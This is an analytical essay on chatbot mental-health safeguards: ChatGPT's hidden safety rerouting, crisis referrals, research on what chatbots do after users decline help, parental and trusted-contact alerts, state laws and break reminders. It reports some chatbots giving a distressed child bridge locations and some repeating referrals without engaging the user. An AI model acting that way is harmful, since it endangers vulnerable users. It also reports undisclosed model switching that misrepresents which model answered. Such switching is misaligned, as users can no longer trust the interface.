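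Lex had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus, and several of the diverted messages were friendly remarks to it. There was no sign of distress in "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus," or in a question about how Nexus's view differed from that of the underlying language model.

Two similar messages attracted the most attention. GPT-5 responded to "Distil that last reply for me", while the safety model responded to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Both ask for a summary, and the obvious difference is that the second adds praise and a name. But the requests are also worded slightly differently, and each message presumably followed different text, which the router may have taken into account. The comparison is therefore not an A/B test, in which only one thing changes, although Lex calls it one.

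The analysis establishes that the router diverted harmless messages. Lex found several clear cases, and one would have been enough. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users confirmed similar results, so Lex's findings are unlikely to be a fluke in one account.

The 48 exchanges cannot show how often this happened, because they all came from one person who spoke to ChatGPT as a named character, which most people probably do not do. Other users' reports do not show the rate either, because people who notice a strange switch are more likely to post than people who notice nothing.

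It also cannot explain why the router acted as it did. Lex concludes that OpenAI was policing affectionate relationships with the chatbot. That is possible, since OpenAI was working on emotional reliance at the time, and the router would then have been working as intended. But a classifier meant to detect distress might have misclassified warmth as distress, or OpenAI might have set a low threshold during an early test. The router might also have responded mainly to earlier messages in the conversation rather than the latest one.

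A better experiment could separate some of these explanations by sending each message in a fresh chat, with and without the praise and with and without the name, and repeating every version many times. If the name alone triggered the switch in a new chat, the earlier conversation could not be the cause. Lex calls the evidence irrefutable and suggests that OpenAI may have broken consumer law, but 48 exchanges from one user support neither claim.

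### The complaints and OpenAI's replies

Users' most obvious objection was that ChatGPT displayed no notice when the substitute model answered, so they had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it. The Decoder reported that some critics found this patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying users were angry at being switched from the model they had picked, and that they could not turn the switching off. They saw the choice of model as part of the product. If a subscriber selects GPT-4o and GPT-5 answers, the model menu is wrong for that message, even if the reply is good.

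The timing made the switch between models worse, because the router was most likely to act just after someone had written something personal, which is when users most notice a change of voice. A person who hesitates for an hour before admitting that their marriage is ending may read a cooler, more careful reply as disapproval.

OpenAI had announced the policy weeks earlier, but its three public statements did not make clear which messages would be rerouted. The announcement gave signs of "acute distress" as its example. Turley's statement referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much larger category that includes most conversations about love, family or death. The release note of 3 October mentioned acute distress again, but only as an example of what the router might divert.

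Turley's main defence was that ChatGPT already switched models for questions that needed extra thought, and that both kinds of switch served the same goal of giving answers in line with the Model Spec. The comparison is technically sound, since one router does both jobs, but it is weaker from the user's point of view. Someone with a hard maths problem wants a correct answer and usually welcomes the extra thought, while someone who chose GPT-4o for its warmth may not want the reply that OpenAI considers safer.

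His assurance that each switch was temporary is more persuasive. A user who mentioned a bereavement on Monday did not lose GPT-4o for the rest of the week. But the assurance is less helpful in a long emotional conversation, where the router may flag one message after another and keep the user from their chosen model for most of the evening.

Overriding a user's choice of model is easier to justify for a minor, though a short notice about the switch would do a teenager no harm. The routing policy announced in September 2025 applied equally to all users, including adults, for whom the justification is weaker.

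### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first withdrew the model on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 launched, but restored it for paying users within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. It announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that developers could still use an older November 2024 version through OpenAI's programming interface.

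The retirement limited user agency in a different way than rerouting did. Rerouting hid some model changes from users, but GPT-4o still answered their other messages. The retirement came with about two weeks' notice and a public date, so users knew what was happening, but afterwards they could no longer choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It also ended the router's most contentious use, which was interrupting GPT-4o conversations.

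*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) helps explain what the protesting users felt they had lost. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August 2025 dispute. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person wrote that losing access to it without warning was a huge blow to their creative business.

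Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned the loss were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai reads this as a sign that the forced change turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Part of the link may come from the categories themselves, because the rights category included words about choice and consent, which people who complain about losing a choice are likely to use.

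Wu's study is larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model assigned each post one main theme. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, settings or safety mechanisms, compared with 15.3% about how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. Rerouting therefore seems to have been a smaller grievance than the company's general conduct, although more posts may have mentioned routing in passing.

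About 40% of the classifiable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could give two reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected Japanese and English comments on the August switch, also shows that people made the same request for different reasons. A Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost friend asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. An English-speaking user who found the new model worse at reasoning wanted the same thing.

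These studies cannot show how common such feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who post under a protest hashtag are also unlikely to be typical. The posts do show that attachment was only one motive, so a company that treats every objection as a sign of emotional reliance will misread many of its critics.

Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. They called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no difference in measured empathy between the models. The models differed in how they handled safety, which users could not easily see. That finding weakens the claim that OpenAI made its chatbot less caring, but an empathy score may miss what people valued, such as familiar phrases or a willingness to play along with a joke.

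### Silence, notice, reasons and consent

OpenAI could have used the same substitute model and told users more about it. The options differ mainly in how much users learn about the switch and whether they can do anything about it.

| Approach | What the user knows | What the user can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent switch, disclosed on request | Nothing, unless they think to ask | Little, since they may not notice | Damages trust once users find out |
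| Visible notice | Which model wrote the reply | Ask about it, or go elsewhere | Interrupts a personal moment |
| Notice with a reason | Why the switch happened | Correct a mistake, if the product allows it | May label a healthy user as distressed |
| Consent | What will happen, before it happens | Accept or refuse | People at risk may refuse |

A silent switch has the advantage of drawing no attention to itself. A person who has just mentioned suicide may need a kind reply more than they need to know which model wrote it. A banner announcing the transfer could make them feel that the chatbot had passed them to someone else, much like the abrupt refusals that *Even GPT Can Reject Me* warns about.

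Research on the end of AI companions, however, suggests that users should be told about a switch. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions, recommends explicit closure over ambiguous loss, meaning a loss that is never clearly confirmed. A silent switch creates a small version of that ambiguity, because the name and the window stay the same while the voice changes. But rerouting one message is a much smaller change than ending a companion, and a notice in the middle of a crisis may not work like a warning before a farewell.

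Telling users why they were rerouted makes an error easier to contest but also more unpleasant. Lex points out that when OpenAI justified the router by citing acute distress, it implicitly treated every rerouted user as a possible crisis case. Someone who had written "That's amazing, Nexus" would be baffled to learn that the system had flagged them as in danger. A neutral explanation, such as "ChatGPT uses this model for personal topics", would avoid that but tell the user less.

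Secrecy might also keep users from learning how to avoid the safeguard. This is a serious argument when a system is looking for people who want to hurt others. It is weaker for rerouting, because users can avoid the substitute model by rephrasing the message or opening another chatbot, and people learned about the router anyway.

Asking for consent gives users the most control, but it works badly if the product asks at the moment of danger. A person in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no need for a more cautious model. Adults could instead decide beforehand, in the settings, whether sensitive messages should go to a different model. OpenAI already gives adults a similar choice about whether to name a trusted contact. Some people at risk would still opt out. Whether a company should let them is a harder question, because it depends on when protecting adults from themselves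 is justified.

For adults, the strongest case is for a small label naming the model that wrote the reply, with an explanation one click away. The label interrupts very little and does not imply that the user is unwell. Users who dislike the reply can also see that the model they chose did not write it. However, some distressed users would notice the label and feel handed over, and the research on endings does not show how many.

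### Rerouting in late 2026

OpenAI has since dropped most automatic switching but kept an exception for safety. On 11 December 2025, it stopped moving Free and Go users to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need one. Gizmodo reported that sensitive queries would no longer go to the reasoning model either, partly because OpenAI considered the new GPT-5.2 Instant better able to handle them. It also noted that the change saved the company money.

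On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to deeper reasoning for its Plus and Pro subscribers as well. According to that day's release notes, "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes." OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this exception in October. By early December, OpenAI had removed the page's whole passage on automatic switching, including the exception. The edit may have been tidying and does not show that safety switching ended.

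The wording also does not make clear what "safety" covers. OpenAI has extra checks for risky requests about biology and cybersecurity, and the exception might apply to those requests, to users in distress, or to both. A message about suicide can therefore probably still change which model answers. OpenAI does not specify in its public notes which messages trigger a switch, which model takes over, or whether the user sees a notice.

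Rerouting a sensitive message may now change the chatbot's voice less. When a Plus or Pro user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol powers every thinking level available on those plans except the separate Pro option. OpenAI could therefore give the same model more time to respond to a sensitive message instead of switching models. Subscribers can still select older models, however, and those who do could have a message sent to a different model, as GPT-4o users did.

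A separate dispute shows why a label would have to be reliable. In August 2026, a subscriber wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that a smaller model was answering although the interface still showed "5.6 Sol used". Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said the company may limit access to some models because of account activity, and declined to give details of the checks. The dispute was not about wellbeing, and the subscriber may have misidentified the model. But if the interface can name the wrong model, users learn little from a label or from asking which model is answering.

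OpenAI is the clearest known example of a company that reroutes messages for users' wellbeing. Anthropic's published protocol for Claude.ai describes a crisis banner but does not mention a change of model. This is only weak evidence that Claude.ai doesn't reroute messages, because a router can work without users seeing it. ChatGPT's users discovered its safety model only because the model's name appeared in technical data. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or Character.AI switch models for the same reason as OpenAI.

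## Pointing users to crisis help and alerting other people

When a user talks about suicide, most chatbots keep the same model and usually give the number of a crisis line. The company may also alert someone outside the conversation or add instructions that change how the model replies.

### Crisis lines and banners

A crisis line can appear in the model's reply or in a separate part of the screen. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to refer users in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line, users in Britain to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to an international directory. On Claude.ai, a banner offers helplines and a chat with a trained professional. Anthropic says ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, supplies the contacts.

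A referral written by the model can fit the conversation, but it depends on training whose effect may weaken in long chats. A banner appears whenever the classifier triggers, even if the model's reply is poor, but it can't respond to someone who says they called the helpline last month and nobody answered.

Anthropic also gives Claude written rules for responding to users in crisis and publishes some of them in its *System Prompts*. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 instructed Claude to express concern directly and offer resources, but not to ask "safety assessment questions", which clinicians use to judge how close someone is to acting. If a distressed user asked about bridges or medications, Claude was to withhold the information and respond to the distress. Claude was also not to promise that a helpline would keep a call confidential or not involve the authorities, because practices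 vary. This rule helps keep users from being misled about what a call could lead to, since someone who expects confidentiality and then meets a police officer may never call again.

In September 2026, Anthropic added a rule that its Claude Fable 5.1 model should not tell people that self-harm helps them, even if they say it does. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) interprets the rule as a way to counter the model's trained tendency to please.

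Such instructions can make a large difference. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this by updating the instructions on Claude.ai. Outsiders can check only part of this work. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core instructions for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

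### Instructions added to long chats

Anthropic can also add text to the end of a user's message. Its April 2026 instructions describe a "long_conversation_reminder", which helps Claude remember its rules as a chat grows. Claude is supposed to follow the reminder when relevant and otherwise respond normally. Putting the rules last presumably gives them more influence than putting them hundreds of messages earlier.

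Some users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning and disliked it. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes instructions to skip praise, criticise weak claims and avoid reinforcing beliefs if the person shows signs of mania or psychosis. Someone who had spent an evening developing a theory with Claude might therefore see a note about psychosis just before Claude's replies became less warm. One user complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

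The reminder told Claude what to do if it noticed symptoms, but did not declare anyone ill. The April instructions contained almost the same rule from the start of every chat. Those instructions also told Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as a loss of contact with reality. But according to Fitzgerald, the reminder was triggered by a conversation's length, whatever its topic, so a programmer would be as likely to trigger it in a long chat as someone in a manic episode. Repeating a rule about psychosis might also make the model more likely to see symptoms that are not there. Fitzgerald offers users' accounts of this but no test or count.

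He proposes making such instructions invisible, but this conflicts with his wish that users know what changes and be able to opt out. Hiding the reminder would spare some users an insult, but they might be angry if they discovered it, as users were about ChatGPT's hidden rerouting. It would be better to keep the advice against flattery in all long chats and add the mental-health instructions only when something in the conversation calls for them.

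### Ending a conversation

A chatbot could also refuse to continue, as the Raines argue ChatGPT should have done. Claude has a tool for ending chats, but the known rules for it mainly concern abuse. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Fable 5's published instructions let Claude end a chat after one warning if a user mistreated it, while Fable 5.1's do not mention the tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the reply described unpublished rules that allow the model to end a chat at the user's request, or as a last resort against persistent abuse or harmful behaviour, but a model's account of its own hidden instructions is weak evidence.

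Ending a conversation would stop a chatbot from making a suicidal person's situation worse, but it would also leave that person alone at a dangerous moment. Ending the chat is therefore hard to justify if the chatbot can keep talking safely.

### When the user declines help

People often turn down crisis referrals. Most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide do not call it, and willingness to seek help tends to fall as symptoms get worse. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to these refusals.

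In September 2026, researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user answered, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

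The researchers counted any suggestion to contact or be near another person as a referral, even a passing reminder that 988 was available. They used a language model from Mistral, whose chatbots were not in the test, to identify the replies that contained a referral. They then used xAI's Grok 4.3 to code the replies for other content, such as questions about the user's safety. A team member coded 100 replies separately, and the results matched Grok's on 91% of judgements.

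In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. The chatbots differed in how many refusals they continued through before they stopped recommending help. The average was 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

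| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Replies to a refusal that asked about safety | Replies to a refusal that offered to keep talking | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 26% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 98% | 83% |
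| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 100% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 97% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to ignoring the refusal and putting pressure on the user. When someone wanted to talk, it repeated the referral, almost never offered to continue the conversation and rarely asked whether they were safe. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the refusal but kept asking about safety, and in three-quarters of conversations it mentioned outside help again after the subject changed. A chatbot can therefore drop a referral without abandoning the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro also accepted the refusal but almost never mentioned outside help again.

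Accepting a user's refusal of help can also be risky. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When a user declined a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone for the night, but it could also make a person who is already avoiding other people more emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

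Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it, although suicide-prevention training for laypeople emphasises this question. Someone who can't afford a therapist needs a different answer from someone who fears that a helpline will send the police. Asking about the obstacle respects an adult's refusal better than repeating a helpline number, and it is more useful than dropping the subject.

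The severity of the opening statement made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots kept recommending help through 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to act. Severity had more effect on whether they brought up outside help again after the change of subject. They did so in 40% of conversations that opened with a passive wish and 68% of those that opened with a stated intention.

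In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot stopped pointing users to crisis help after fewer repetitions. The average number of repetitions fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. Nepal and colleagues warn against assuming that newer versions are safer. But fewer repetitions are worse for users only if repetition helps them, and Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

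The results may not match what people see in the apps, because the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the companies' usual instructions or banners. The missing instructions matter especially for Claude. The tested Claude models asked about safety in over 90% of their replies to a refusal, but Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to avoid safety assessment questions in its April instructions for Claude.ai. The simulated user also never explained or softened a refusal and had no age, so the study cannot show whether chatbots treat a teenager's refusal differently from an adult's.

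### What child safety experts preferred to a refusal

Referring a child to help is harder because the person they would naturally turn to may be part of the problem. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) explored such cases in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, an interview study with 19 practitioners in the United States, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists. Each participant saw two or three invented messages from a child in trouble, each with two real chatbot replies. The team based its 12 scenarios on documented harms to children and chose replies that differed in length, whether they refused, and whether they recommended human support.

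The practitioners thought a bare refusal could do harm. One called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up or connection. Another said a child who had always been told they were on their own would take a refusal as proof that they could never ask for support.

They preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked about the situation before giving advice and led to a person who could help. Most wanted the chatbot to connect the child with human support. They also wanted shorter replies that listed the most useful contact first, such as a school counsellor. Some accepted a larger role for chatbots when no other help was available, such as suggesting breathing exercises during a crisis. One thought none of these conversations should happen in ChatGPT.

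The wording of a referral mattered too. A child who does not see a relationship as abusive is unlikely to call a line with "sexual assault" in its name. One practitioner warned that telling children that school staff must report abuse, though true, could scare them out of seeking help. Leaving it out might encourage a child to speak, but the child would then learn that staff must report the abuse only after disclosing it. It would be fairer to explain gently what a counsellor may have to report.

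Continuing to answer isn't always better than refusing. One chatbot suggested gifts for a 14-year-old's 33-year-old partner without mentioning the age gap. Another gave the locations of high bridges to a child who had just failed a test. When a chatbot advised a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous. That disagreement supports asking about a child's home life before suggesting they talk to a parent.

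These are professional judgements of single replies, made in July and August 2025 about the models of that time. Cha and colleagues did not observe how children responded.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert reaches someone who, unlike a chatbot, can be physically present with the person in danger. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 and Trusted Contact, a similar feature for adults, in May 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and the Trusted Contact announcement.

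| | Parent alert | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who opts in | A parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts | An adult user names one adult, who has a week to accept |
| What triggers an alert | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or the closure of an account over violent conversations | A serious self-harm concern |
| Who checks first | Trained reviewers, though the process may differ for account closures | Trained reviewers, who aim to finish within an hour |
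| What the recipient learns | The type of concern, with no transcript | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript |
| How to withdraw | Either side can unlink, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does | Either side can end the arrangement |

Before an alert goes out, ChatGPT warns adult users that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves, according to OpenAI. This preserves some choice in a crisis, because the user can tell the contact first. OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't describe a similar warning for teenagers, although they would benefit from one too.

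OpenAI has also taken different approaches to contacting emergency services for adults and minors. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A month later, in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

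The best argument for Trusted Contact is that people can choose their contact while they are well. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) quotes the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts. Members of her focus groups asked for a way to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. An adult who does this has consented to the alert in a way that someone in crisis might not be able to.

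But the feature helps only people who know about it and have someone to name. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which may make them reluctant to nominate a friend.

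For teenagers, the argument for alerts depends more on a parent's responsibility to protect them. OpenAI prefers a mistaken alert to no alert, which is reasonable when the parent is supportive, because a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

Alerting parents may, however, lead teenagers to confide less. Cha and colleagues cite research that children can withhold sensitive information when they have no assurance of confidentiality. A teenager who expects an alert may switch to another chatbot or write nothing. Omitting the transcript from the alert protects some privacy, but the parent will still want to know what happened. OpenAI has not reported how alerts affect what teenagers are willing to write.

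Alerts pose a greater danger when a teenager's home is unsafe. Cha and colleagues point out that the guardian who receives an alert may be the person causing the harm. Suppose a boy writes that he wants to hurt himself because his father beats him. His father would learn that there is a self-harm concern and might punish the boy for talking. The boy could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would tell his father. He could not link a second guardian either, because each teenager can link to only one.

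Reviewers could reduce this risk by checking for signs of abuse before alerting a parent. Teenagers could also name a relative or counsellor to receive the alert instead. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways for teenagers to name a trusted contact with parental oversight, but that oversight would defeat the purpose if an abusive parent could veto the choice.

### Crisis protocols in state law

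At least twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by December 2026, based on a 1 September count in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Many bar companies from offering a chatbot in the state without one. These duties protect adults as well as minors, unlike California's Adam's Law. Several states also require protocols for other dangers, such as eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others.

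Most of the laws apply to chatbots with humanlike features that can sustain a relationship. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

Companies covered by California's law must publish their protocols and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The number of referrals is weak evidence of whether they help, and a company could raise it by showing crisis lines to people who do not need them.

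Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral, so a law that requires only a referral would not distinguish Gemini 3.7 Flash from Claude Opus 5.5. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring a way to escalate the response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Oregon's law is the most specific about what happens after a referral. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention". Tobey and colleagues report that the company has to design it using "clinical best practices and expertise". Showing the same crisis number again seems unlikely to qualify. Asking about safety and the obstacles to getting help would fit the wording better and would not require the company to alert anyone against the user's wishes. But clinicians have not yet tested which response works best in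 a chatbot, so companies will have to adapt practices developed for conversations between people.

The duty also depends on what the user writes next. A user who declines help and keeps talking about suicide should trigger it, but one who declines and changes the subject might not, even if the danger is the same.

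## Break reminders and reminders that the chatbot is not human

A break reminder needs only a timer, so it avoids most of the errors and privacy problems of detecting distress, which a crisis referral depends on. It also reaches people a distress classifier would not flag, such as a student who has spent the whole evening asking about exam topics.

### ChatGPT's pop-up

ChatGPT's break reminder appears during what OpenAI calls "long sessions". It opens with "Just checking in", says the user has been chatting for a while and suggests a break. Two buttons appear below, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* notes that users have to click or tap before they can continue.

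OpenAI's break reminder has two buttons, one to continue chatting and one marked "This was helpful", so a user who wants to take a break has to close the window. OpenAI could use clicks on the second button to count how many people liked the reminder, but someone can click it and go straight back to typing. It would be more useful to know how many people leave within a few minutes and how soon they return, but OpenAI has not published those figures.

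The company did not disclose how long a session has to last before the pop-up appears, or how long a user has to pause before the timer restarts. It promised to keep adjusting the timing so that reminders "feel natural and helpful". That is a weak standard, since being easy to ignore may be what makes a reminder feel natural. Without a published threshold, users also cannot tell whether a reminder has appeared when it should.

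In a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Popups for "can you take a break"*, the user randyjmontana complained that ChatGPT's break reminder appeared whenever they returned from a PDF or PowerPoint file. They reported 100 pop-ups in four hours. The person who replied thought this might be unintended and knew of no documented setting that would turn the reminders off permanently. A single complaint does not show how common the problem is, and the number may be exaggerated. But it shows a weakness of any timer, which cannot distinguish someone preparing slides from someone struggling to stop.

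### Timing and effort

A company could instead base reminders on the content of conversations. It might leave the office worker alone and interrupt a user who has begun to describe the chatbot as their only friend. But this would require scanning conversations and would produce false positives, problems that timed reminders avoid. The interruption would also feel more personal than a timed one, because a user who has just confessed to being lonely may take it as a comment on their loneliness.

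Some designs interrupt users and explain why. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a third-party tool that tells users why a particular reply or pattern of use may call for caution. The concerns it covers include excessive engagement, social isolation, flattery and made-up facts. Telling a user that the chatbot has agreed with everything for an hour gives them a reason to stop that "you've been chatting a while" does not.

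*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chatbot could also become more emotionally distant as someone's use increases and encourage them to spend time with other people. This might discourage reliance without a pop-up. But a lonely person could feel rejected by the change, and if the company didn't tell them about it, it would be repeating the mistake it made with hidden rerouting.

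Reminders can also be easier or harder to dismiss. If one click is enough, a regular user may soon dismiss the message without reading it. A delay of, say, 30 seconds before the button works would make that harder. It would also annoy people who had good reason to continue, and a long enough delay would amount to a time limit.

Engadget compares ChatGPT's pop-up to the break messages in some Nintendo games. YouTube gives users more control. According to YouTube's *Take a break reminder*, its version pauses the video until the viewer dismisses it or presses play, and viewers choose how often it appears. It is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off by default for adults, but anyone can change the setting. The same arrangement would suit chatbots because it gives teenagers a prompt they might not have asked for and lets adults decide whether they want one.

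### Whether long use causes harm

A break reminder helps only if long use is harmful, the user takes in the message and stops, and stopping leaves them better off. Most of the research is about whether long use is harmful.

In the best-known trial, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher on problematic use and emotional dependence, and emotional dependence had the strongest association with time spent.

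These associations do not show that the extra time caused the harm. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. The analysis controlled for initial loneliness, but someone whose month was going badly might both talk to ChatGPT more and end up lonelier. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season.

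Even the randomised comparisons are hard to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although the advantage shrank with heavier use. But the voices led people to talk for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 minutes by text. Because the assignment changed the time spent, adjusting for it can distort the comparison.

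The trial also provides little evidence about the long sessions that reminders are meant to interrupt. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours at a stretch is far outside that range.

Later trials show more clearly what causes attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user. More than 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and the topic, which was either personal matters or politics.

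People assigned to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. At first they rated the chatbot 11 points more engaging than people assigned to the colder versions did, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth session. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern, rising to one in every 11 when the topics were also personal.

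The warm versions neither improved nor worsened people's mental and social health over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A separate group of about 1,500 people, who had only one conversation, were half as likely as those who had a month of conversations to choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. But people were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison cannot establish that repeated use caused the attachment.

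Kirk and colleagues established that attachment depends on how the chatbot behaves, even when conversations last only ten minutes. A break reminder does not change that behaviour. If warmth causes the attachment, a company could do more to reduce it by making its model slightly less friendly than by adding break reminders.

Two trials compared a companion chatbot with another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that there were 183 participants and that, four weeks after the study, the word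 games were more habit-forming than the companion.

The other trial involved nearly 300 first-year students. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia and colleagues assigned students to text a fellow student they did not know, talk to a supportive AI companion or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, and apparently no worse.

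The strongest evidence that use itself matters comes from an experiment that took chatbots away, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and people who kept to the full two weeks received $80.

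People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. However, the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, and the first result on loneliness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), which could have biased the comparison even though the researchers adjusted for missing answers.

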